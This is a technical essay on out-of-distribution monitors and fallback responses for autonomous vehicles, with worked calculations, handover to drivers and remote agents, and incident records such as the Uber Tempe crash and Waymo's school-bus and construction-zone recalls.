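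*Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022) gives the distances travelled before braking at 100 km/h. A faster monitor saves about 25 m at that speed, but braking still accounts for most of the total stopping distance. Small objects at 67 m cover few pixels, so the monitor may have little image data to use.

A late alarm is still useful. If the car at 15 m/s starts to brake only 10 m from the object, it hits the object at about 10 m/s, with less than half its original kinetic energy.

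### Graded responses

The table also shows why slowing down is a good first response to a doubtful alarm. At 10 m/s the car needs only 18 m to stop instead of 34, and it loses little time if the alarm was false. As the evidence grows, the planner can leave more room beside and behind the object. It can then treat the object as a generic obstacle, ignoring labels such as "over-drivable" and not assuming that the object will stay still. If no safe path remains, the planner stops the car.

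The last step puts the car in its minimal risk condition, and where it stops makes a large difference. Stopping in a parking bay keeps the car from becoming an obstacle in a traffic lane. But pulling over takes longer and requires the car to find a free space, so it depends more on perception than braking in the lane does. Slowing down is also not enough for every hazard, as robotaxis that drove into flooded roads have shown.

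Another response is to stop using the sensor whose input raised the alarm. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2022) trained a network to steer a simulated car from camera images. In rain heavier than any in its training data, the car hit a side wall. They suggest that a car could then switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar. This requires knowing what has changed, so their monitor also estimates which feature of the scene, such as rain or brightness, caused the alarm. Switching sensors helps less with an unseen class, because lidar may show where the object is, but the car still can't predict how it is likely to move.

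A vision-language model could in principle choose the response, for example by changing lanes for a mattress but stopping for a fallen power line. If the model takes two seconds to answer, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 30 m in that time. The car would have to slow down first and still be able to carry out any response the model might choose when the answer arrives.

### When to reject a label: Chow's rule

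The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should withhold its answer. If p is the probability that the label is correct, the classifier should reject the label when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a rejection.

If a wrong label causes 100 units of harm on average and an unnecessary slowdown causes 5, the classifier should reject every label with a probability below 95%. If a driver is following closely and the slowdown causes 20 units of harm, the classifier should reject only labels below 80%.

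The rule minimises the expected loss if the probabilities are right, but a softmax score covers only the known classes. The advertising board that scored 97.6% as a stop sign has a calculated expected loss of 0.024 × 100 = 2.4 units. This is less than 5, so the rule accepts the label. The label is certainly wrong, so the true expected loss is 100 units.

To repair the rule, an engineer needs q, the probability that an object with this image belongs to an unseen class. The label is then correct with probability (1 − q)p. Suppose that images like this one are twice as common among objects of unseen classes as among objects of known classes. By Bayes' theorem,

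q = 2u/(1 + u),

where u is again the share of inputs from unseen classes. If u is 0.05, q is 9.5%, the label is correct with a probability of 88.3%, and the expected cost of 11.7 units calls for rejection. If u is 0.001, q is 0.2%, and the expected cost of 2.6 units does not.

The same image can therefore justify a fallback in one place and not in another. But an engineer cannot calculate the factor of two from training data that contain only known classes. A monitor's score is a substitute for it, and the engineer has to estimate from field data how well the score works.

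### Accumulating evidence over frames

A monitor that checks each frame separately raises too many false alarms to control a brake. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combined the conformal p-values of several frames or samples into one number, called a martingale. In its simplest form, each p-value p multiplies the running total by

εp^(ε − 1),

where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. Three frames with p-values of 0.01 raise the total from 1 to 125. One such frame followed by two with p-values of 0.64 raises it only to about 2. The method of Cai and Koutsoukos averages over all values of ε, so that nobody has to choose one.

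They built two monitors. One compares the latest frames, usually 10 or 20 of them, with the training data. The other reconstructs each frame several times and calculates a p-value from each reconstruction error. It then adds up the evidence from successive frames:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + M(t − 1) − δ),

where M is the logarithm of the martingale in their plotted examples, and δ is a constant that drains the total while the frames look familiar. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. In one setting δ was 6 and the threshold was 156. If M were 20 in every frame, S would rise by 14 per frame and trigger an alarm after 12 frames.

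The test used the CARLA driving simulator, where a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stopped car about 100 m ahead. One network estimated the distance from camera images, and a second controlled the brakes to stop the car 1 to 3 m short of the obstacle. Both the distance network and the monitors were trained on scenes with little or no rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain rose above that level. In one of these, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m and the car crashed.

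With suitable settings, both monitors raised an alarm in all 92 rainy runs and in none of the other 108. Other settings produced one or two false alarms. The average delay, measured from when the rain level passed 20, was between 12 and 21 frames. At 20 frames a second, the car covered roughly 15 to 29 m in that time.

By the 3/p rule, 92 runs without a miss imply with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3.3%. But each alarm ended the run, so the experiment did not test whether any fallback could still have stopped the car. Also, the hazard was rain, which changes the whole image and persists. In one ordinary run, a passing speed-limit sign briefly increased the evidence, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm. An object of an unseen class that appears as briefly, or covers as small a part of the image, might also fail to trigger an alarm.

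*Real‐time out‐of‐distribution detection in cyber‐physical systems with learning‐enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) reduced the influence of irrelevant details by giving more weight to the parts of the image that affect the network's output. This should prevent alarms about an odd-looking building beside the road. It could also suppress an alarm about an unfamiliar object on the road if the network ignores that object.

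### Tests on robots with limited hardware

In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested the fallback on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot that drives through a model town, with a Raspberry Pi as its computer. The monitor was trained on images of clear roads, so any obstacle in the lane was unfamiliar. The robot drove towards each of four kinds of obstacle 10 times, and any alarm set its wheel speeds to zero.

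The robot stopped in time in 35 of the 40 runs, or 87.5%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 73% to 96%. In each of the five collisions, the monitor correctly scored an image taken before the crash as unfamiliar, but produced the result only afterward. It typically took about 0.54 seconds per image, whereas its last two calculations before each collision took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds. Yuhas and colleagues suspect that the delays arose partly because the operating system did not guarantee any task a fixed amount of computing time.

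To set a time budget, the engineer therefore needs the longest time the monitor can take to respond, not the average. Sha sets the same timeliness condition for the simple controller.

The alarm threshold was also low, at the 80th percentile of the scores for familiar images, so roughly one familiar image in five would exceed it. When Yuhas and colleagues simulated lower thresholds, the robot stopped further from the obstacle on average but stopped more often when it was in no immediate danger. The robot followed the lane with conventional image processing, so there was no classifier that could mislabel the obstacle. The experiment shows that an alarm about an unfamiliar object can stop a real machine, at least on a test track with stationary obstacles.

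Smaller images and less precise arithmetic make a monitor faster. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran used both to cut one monitor's response time by 37.5% and another's by 51.2%, while AUROC fell by 3.5% and 0.7% respectively. But with colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, the first monitor detected rain no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Its AUROC for unusual brightness was still 0.823, so a test of brightness alone would have missed the failure.

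A monitor can also slow down the classifier it is supposed to protect. Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, ran a monitor, a lane follower and an object detector together on a newer Duckiebot. They dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow, so the object detector could not find the rubber ducks that stood in for pedestrians. The monitor responded within 0.8 seconds and stopped the robot, and it raised no false alarm on a clear track. But the object detector, which took 0.16 seconds per image on its own, became much slower when all three programs shared the processor and memory. A car's time budget would have to include that delay as well.

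### Should a monitor detect unfamiliar inputs or unsafe behaviour?

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), a group led from the University of Pennsylvania, dispute the assumption behind stopping for every unfamiliar input, which is that such inputs are dangerous. Like Guérin and colleagues, they argue that a network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and they add that the machine may stay safe even if the network makes an error. They propose a monitor that directly predicts violations of a safety requirement.

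Lin and colleagues' first example is a simulated cart that balances a pole, controlled by a small network that had learned to keep the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. They then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the cart and pole moved very differently than in training, but the pole stayed up. In an earlier experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos, unusual inputs also did not always cause failure. They painted lines on a simulated road to mislead a steering network. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69, so about a third of the alarms were false if the aim was to predict crashes.

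The method of Lin and colleagues starts with a network that predicts the next five positions of the vehicle from the last five. For a small car in a corridor, the safety requirement was to stay more than 0.3 m from each obstacle. The monitor calculates a safety margin ρ:

ρ = (smallest predicted distance to any obstacle) − 0.3 m.

If the smallest predicted distance is 0.45 m, ρ is 0.15 m. The prediction may overestimate the distance, so the monitor compares ρ with an allowance C based on recent prediction errors and raises an alarm if ρ < C. If C is 0.2 m, it would raise an alarm here.

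The allowance should cover the actual error 90% of the time, even when conditions change. The monitor therefore adjusts its target error rate α after each step:

new α = old α + 0.005 × (0.1 − e),

where e is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 if it did not. The allowance is large enough to cover all but a share α of the recorded errors. An error that exceeds the allowance lowers α from 0.1 to 0.0955, which makes the monitor more cautious. Each step without one raises α by 0.0005, so nine good steps cancel one bad one. Lin and colleagues call this technique adaptive conformal prediction. Unlike an ordinary conformal p-value, it needs no assumption that new inputs resemble the calibration data.

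A larger allowance also causes more false alarms. To limit false alarms, the method saves the sequences it predicted badly and trains additional prediction networks on them. It keeps the old networks and picks whichever network suits the current conditions, which avoids catastrophic forgetting.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated vehicles under conditions absent from the training data. The table gives recall (the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted), then precision.

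| Conditions | Prediction alone | With adaptive allowance | With allowance and additional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, 5 of 21 lidar beams missing | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| Small car, strong noise in the lidar readings | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Race car, up to five other cars instead of one | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

The complete method predicted at least 94% of the violations, and 59% to 79% of its alarms were correct. When lidar beams were missing, the additional training also increased the average warning time from 3.1 to 4.75 steps, out of a possible five.

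The last column describes the monitor after it has collected and learned from data in the new conditions. The middle column is a better guide to a first encounter, and there the monitor missed 44% of the violations when lidar beams were missing. The guarantee is also weak over short periods. Over 200 steps, the small car's longest run, Lin and colleagues' formula guarantees that the allowance covers the error in only about 80% of steps. Even the long-run figure of 90% is an average, so the steps where the allowance falls short could still come just before a crash.

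A larger limitation for unseen classes is that Lin and colleagues assume the monitor receives the map, the vehicle's state and the positions of all obstacles without error. They assume this to separate safety monitoring from object detection. But an object from an unseen class can cause errors in this information. If the perception system misses a concrete block or mistakes it for a leaf, the block is not on the list of obstacles, and ρ indicates a safe margin until the car hits it.

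The argument against stopping for every unfamiliar object is convincing, because most such objects are not in the machine's path. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are still useful, because they can indicate when the list of obstacles may be wrong. A safety monitor can then use larger margins or rely directly on the lidar points. Neither Lin and colleagues nor the other studies above tested the two kinds of monitor together on objects of unseen classes.

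### What frequent fallback costs

Suppose a car passes 1,000 objects an hour and its monitor has the 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate assumed earlier. If 5% of the objects belong to unseen classes, the monitor raises about 93 alarms an hour. If the car stopped for 20 seconds at each alarm, it would be stationary for 31 minutes of every hour. If only 0.1% of the objects belonged to unseen classes, it would still be stationary for 17 minutes. If it stopped only for objects in its path, and these were one in 20, the 31 minutes would fall to about a minute and a half.

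Stopping loses time, and it can also be dangerous. It is safe for a Duckiebot and for most sorting lines, but a car that brakes sharply endangers the people behind it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, and the driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds after the first car brakes. If both brake at 6 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of 22.5 m to avoid a collision. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² and the second at 6 m/s², a gap of about 7 m is enough, but the first car then needs 52.5 m instead of 34 m to avoid the object in front. A monitor that detects objects earlier therefore protects both cars by leaving room for gentler braking, while a low alarm threshold combined with hard braking shifts risk from the car in front to the car behind.

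A stopped vehicle can also block an ambulance or a junction, and many vehicles may stop at once if they share a classifier and meet the same unfamiliar situation. Robotaxis blocked streets in this way during a power outage in San Francisco. A developer who counts only collisions with the unfamiliar object would record these stops as successes.

Restarting after a stop is also a problem, because the object that caused the alarm may still be in view and just as unfamiliar as before. The car can wait for it to move, or creep past at walking pace if there is room. Otherwise, someone has to decide what the object is or what the car should do.

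## Studies of handover to people

When a car has stopped for an object it cannot classify, or cannot stop for it in time, it can pass the problem to a person. A driver on board may have only a few seconds to take the controls. A person responding remotely to a driverless vehicle's request for help can take half a minute or more if the vehicle can safely stand still. People who label pictures for retraining, as in active monitoring, can take days, but their labels help only with later objects.

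### When the driver has to take over

A car with partial automation steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and take over if the system fails to respond. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes two failures of this arrangement. In San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary cars at night at more than 70 mph (113 km/h). Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the impact, and three people died.

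The stationary objects were ordinary cars, so the crashes did not involve an unseen class. The crashes are still relevant because every design that relies on a driver as the last defence assumes that the driver will act when the machine does not.

Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that at long range the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses or bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and that braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. In the Philadelphia crash, automatic emergency braking was still on, but it needs high confidence from radar and camera together. The sensors detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, and their confidence was too low to trigger braking. Ford's design reduced false alarms but left the driver to respond to more of the hazards.

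The San Antonio driver had a clear view of the stopped car for about 400 m, or 12 seconds at his speed. A camera tracked his eyes, and the system twice warned him to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Neither warning was about the stopped car. In the last five seconds he looked mainly at the navigation screen, and his final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds.

During those five seconds, the monitoring system rated him as attentive. It gave a warning after five seconds of continuous looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver who looked away for 4.9 seconds between such glances could therefore avoid a warning indefinitely while watching the road only 4% of the time. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, expects a warning after three seconds, or when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look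 at the road resets that count.

The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone, and was driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) asked the US road safety regulator to require monitoring systems that add up short glances. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds for partial automation.

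The time an attentive driver needs to respond is easier to measure in a simulator. In an experiment by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead, just after drivers looked up from a display inside the car. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and collided more often. These drivers were steering the car themselves. A driver using automation must also realise that the system will not respond, so a takeover probably takes longer.

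With a response time of 2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the San Antonio driver would have needed about 160 m to stop, well within his clear view. The Philadelphia driver would have needed about 151 m, or 74 m at the speed limit. The road allowed a clear view of at least 160 m, but a car ahead of her had probably hidden the stopped cars for part of that distance before it swerved out of the way. Handover can thus leave little or no margin at high speed, even if the driver is sober and watching.

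Better automation can make drivers less attentive. The NTSB cites a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues in which drivers of a manufacturer's newer systems did considerably more things unrelated to driving than drivers of its earlier systems, which steered for shorter periods without interruption. In a 2025 road study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers whose system required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Other drivers have noticed a hazard and still waited for the car to deal with it. A system that shares the steering with the driver and keeps the lane less precisely can partly remedy this by encouraging the driver to stay involved.

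More advanced systems let the driver stop watching, and prompt the driver to take over when they reach their limits. UN Regulation 157 (2020) has governed the approval of such automated lane keeping systems since January 2021. A British proposal of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would require active systems to cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authorities.

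A warning period protects the driver only if the system detects the problem early enough. At 100 km/h, a ten-second warning requires detection 278 m ahead. A car can do that for the end of a mapped motorway, because the map gives its position. For an unfamiliar object that covers only a few pixels even at 67 m, the car has to use a fallback first and involve the driver afterwards.

### The school-bus case

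Driverless taxis have nobody on board to take over. Waymo operates them in several US cities, and its vehicles can send questions to remote agents. These agents provide remote assistance, meaning they give the vehicle information or advice but do not drive it.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing to let children on or off, which is illegal in all 50 states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, the vehicle stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. By 5 December the Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passes and the Atlanta district of six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000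 vehicles over faulty software*.

Waymo's recall report to the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles. It attributes the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, rather than to the classifier failing to recognise the buses or their signals. The release changed how the vehicles predicted the intentions of other road users. Waymo had also designed the vehicles to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the change, a vehicle that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on to clear the road, because its software calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

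On this account, the fault was in how prediction and planning interacted. School buses were already a known class, so training the classifier on more pictures of them would not have corrected it. The rule about priority vehicles was older than the release and had not caused this behaviour before. Engineers who tested only the new prediction method might have recorded an improvement.

The first known event took place on 22 September, and Waymo finished installing the correction eight weeks later, on 17 November. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. The two school districts counted 26 incidents, so some may have had other causes. The update also made other changes to how the vehicles behave near school buses. When Waymo announced the recall, it said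 it considered the fixes sufficient and would not meet Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

A preliminary NTSB account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on 12 January 2026 that involved a remote agent. A school bus in Austin had stopped to pick up students in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle approached from the opposite direction and was the first to stop. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered. Nobody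 was hit.

The vehicle had stopped safely, so the fallback had worked until the handover led to an illegal pass. A person's answer is therefore another label with its own error rate, and a system has to weigh it against the evidence it already has.

Suppose the vehicle's software gives a probability of 90% that the object is a school bus with active signals, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After one "No", Bayes' theorem gives

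0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 15.5%.

There is still about a one-in-six chance that children are crossing the road in front of the vehicle. If wrongly passing the bus causes 100 units of harm and waiting longer causes 5, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, the vehicle should stay put and ask a second person. A second "No" lowers the probability to about 0.4% if the two agents err independently. Their errors may be related, for instance if both look at the same unclear picture. Waymo has not published the real probabilities.

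Two days after the account came out, a trade magazine published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause. "Human error" is also an incomplete explanation, because the vehicle needed human help with a bus whose lights were flashing in daylight, and because Waymo's system let the vehicle proceed on a single answer. Uncertainty in perception may have contributed in January, although Waymo's explanation of the earlier incidents did not mention it. Two similar violations in the same city can therefore have different causes, which a count of violations does not distinguish.

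NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the software correction had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, and says NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later reports. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

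Most of the incidents happened after the correction, but the rate may still have fallen. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction was complete, while almost a year passed between the correction and the query. However, a complete remedy should have left almost no incidents, so either the correction was inadequate or some incidents had causes it did not address, such as a wrong answer from a remote agent.

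### How many people a fleet needs

Every question occupies a person for a while. If N vehicles each ask q questions an hour and an answer takes s seconds, the average number of people busy at any moment is

N × q × s / 3,600.

If each of 1,000 vehicles sends one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about 8 people are always busy answering. At ten questions an hour per vehicle, the fleet needs about 83 people.

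A company has to employ more people than it needs on average, because questions arrive at irregular intervals. In the standard queueing model, with independent questions and answer times that vary around an average of 30 seconds, nine people on duty would leave a vehicle waiting an average of 34 seconds before anyone looked at its question. The average wait falls to 9 seconds with ten people and 1.4 seconds with 12.

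The numbers are much larger if a monitor sends all its alarms to people. In the earlier example, a car had about 93 alarms an hour when 5% of the objects it passed belonged to unseen classes. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would keep about 770 people busy. If only 0.1% of the objects belonged to unseen classes, the fleet would still need about 420 people, almost all of them checking false alarms. If the cars asked only about objects in their path, and one object in 20 was in the path, the totals would fall to 39 and 21 people. Handover is therefore practical only if the system first discards most of the alarms itself.

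These estimates assume that vehicles need help independently of each other. On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and some vehicles waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its vehicles to pull over.

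Waymo published neither the number of requests nor the number of agents on duty, but we can estimate the work involved. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required one 30-second answer, the agents would have had 58 hours of work, enough to keep ten people busy for six hours. If half the requests had come within a single hour, 29 people would have been needed to answer them. By this estimate, a large operator could have managed the total amount of work, and the backlog arose because many requests came at once, answers took longer than 30 seconds, or few agents were on duty. The estimate leaves out vehicles that got stuck and never crossed, and those that asked more than once.

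A backlog can stop most of a fleet. Suppose 12 agents serve 1,000 vehicles, and an outage causes each vehicle to send them a question after every six minutes of driving. The agents can answer 1,440 questions an hour, so each vehicle gets an answer about every 42 minutes and is stopped for about 36 of them. At any moment, about 860 vehicles are stopped in the road, although the same 12 agents kept the average wait below two seconds on an ordinary day.

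Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if remote assistance treats each vehicle separately. Separate treatment also duplicates work, because one person could confirm once for a whole district that the signals are dark. Waymo's main correction takes a similar approach by giving vehicles information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its larger fleet.

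Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, saw a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A dark traffic light is a familiar object in an unusual state, but a new class of object could also trigger many requests for help at once. If a rental company put thousands of unfamiliar scooters on the streets overnight, vehicles across the city would start requesting remote assistance the same morning.

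### Rare alarms, false alarms and learning when to ask

People are worse at detecting hazards they do not expect. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people detected 80% of the hazards after seeing the scene for less than half a second. In another experiment, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of hazards that were sudden and obvious. An agent who checks alarms from a vehicle that rarely meets unseen classes is in a similar position.

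False alarms make this worse because agents can be right without paying attention. If unseen classes make up 0.1% of inputs, an agent who dismissed every alarm from the same monitor without looking would be right more than 98% of the time, and a manager who measured only accuracy would see an excellent record. At 5%, the agent would be right about half the time, and somebody would soon notice. A company can test for this habit by mixing in cases whose answer it already knows, as airports do when they show X-ray screeners pictures of fake weapons.

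Methods known as learning to defer try to choose the questions better. Unlike Chow's rule, they take into account that the person may be wrong. If C is the cost of a wrong decision, p the probability that the classifier's label is correct, h the probability that the person's answer is wrong, and k the cost of asking, including the delay, the system should ask when

(1 − p) × C > h × C + k.

With C = 100, h = 0.02 and k = 3, the system should ask whenever the classifier is less than 95% sure. If long queues raise k to 20, it should ask only below 78%. If k is 3 but tired agents are wrong 10% of the time (h = 0.10), it should ask below 87%. In practice, h differs from one kind of picture to another, and the system estimates it from past cases that both the classifier and a person answered. It can learn, for example, that people read a dirty road sign better than the classifier does but are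 no better at judging whether a distant van is moving.

Unseen classes cause the same difficulty here as for Chow's rule. The past cases contain no examples of them, so the system has no reliable value for p or h and may never hand the input over to a person. For a new class, h may well be low, since a person is not limited to the classifier's list of classes and usually recognises a scooter at once.

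That advantage depends on how the system phrases the question. The vehicle in Austin sent a yes-or-no question about one known class. If an agent answers "no" to "is this a bicycle?", the answer rules out only one label, and the vehicle still cannot predict how the object will move. An open question such as "what is this, and how should I pass it?" would make better use of the agent, but it takes longer to answer. If the answer took 60 seconds instead of 30, the fleet of 1,000 vehicles would keep 17 people busy instead of 8.

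## Records of deployed vehicles: investigations, recalls and crash statistics

When automated vehicles fail on public roads, safety investigators publish reports on individual crashes, manufacturers file recall reports, and regulators and companies publish crash counts.

Such records can establish that a failure happened and what the investigator or the manufacturer thinks caused it. They seldom show the classifier's internal state, such as its labels and softmax scores at each moment, because the company holds the logs. Recall reports give especially little detail. The form that manufacturers send to NHTSA has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, left it empty in their 2026 reports on construction zones, floods and smoke. Waymo gave a partial explanation elsewhere on the form.

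The records also omit successes, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. If a fleet mishandles 13 road closures, its failure rate could be one in 20 or one in 20,000, depending on how many closures it handled well.

A failure can occur because the object's class was missing from the classifier's list, because the classifier missed or mislabelled an object of a known class, or because the vehicle recognised the object but responded wrongly. Adding a class to the list helps only in the first case.

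### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB obtained the car's logs and published the sequence of labels the car's software had assigned to her in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

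Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software first took her for a vehicle. The lidar data then led to these labels and predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
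| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle would follow its lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the object's past positions. It therefore treated a person walking towards the car's lane, whose label kept changing, as a series of new objects that were either stationary or moving along the adjacent lane.

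The sensors had located the pedestrian throughout. Two positions and the time between them are enough to estimate a velocity, however the object is labelled. If she was walking steadily, a straight line through her earlier positions would have led into the car's path.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that its design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so it might have predicted her path incorrectly even with the right label. People and bicycles were both known classes, but the classifier mislabelled an unusual combination of the two. Its label was also unstable, which led the prediction module to make a wrong forecast.

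The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was coming, then held back braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard, and it relied on the operator to act in the meantime. After the delay, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash, so the software began only a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

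The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from her and moving at 19.3 m/s. Stopping at Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s² takes 26.6 m from that speed, so braking immediately would still have hit her, but at about 17 mph and with a fifth of the energy. Full braking 0.3 seconds earlier, when the software detected an "other" object partly in the car's lane, would have stopped the car just short of her.

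The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, the system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation, the revised software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

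### Freeway construction zones in 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways and that collisions at higher speeds are more severe (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

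NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, describes the failures of the following spring. On 11 April, one Waymo vehicle in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of freeway closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

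These 13 incursions happened on only three days. Vehicles that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at similar closures, so the 13 events provide less information than 13 independent events would. For the same reason, one fault can put several vehicles among road workers in a single night.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo wrote that its vehicles had entered construction zones because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the zone. The first is a planning problem and the second a perception problem, but Waymo's report does not separate the incidents by cause.

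An unseen class is an unlikely explanation for either. Cones and closure signs are among the most common objects on American roads, so a developer is unlikely to have left them out of the training data. But the meaning of cones in a construction zone depends on their arrangement, and the same cones can mark a lane that is closed or one that has shifted. A classifier can therefore label every cone correctly without determining where the vehicle may drive.

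The remedy addressed both possibilities. The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the vehicle when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also enabled remote agents to give more help to vehicles that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and finished by 29 June.

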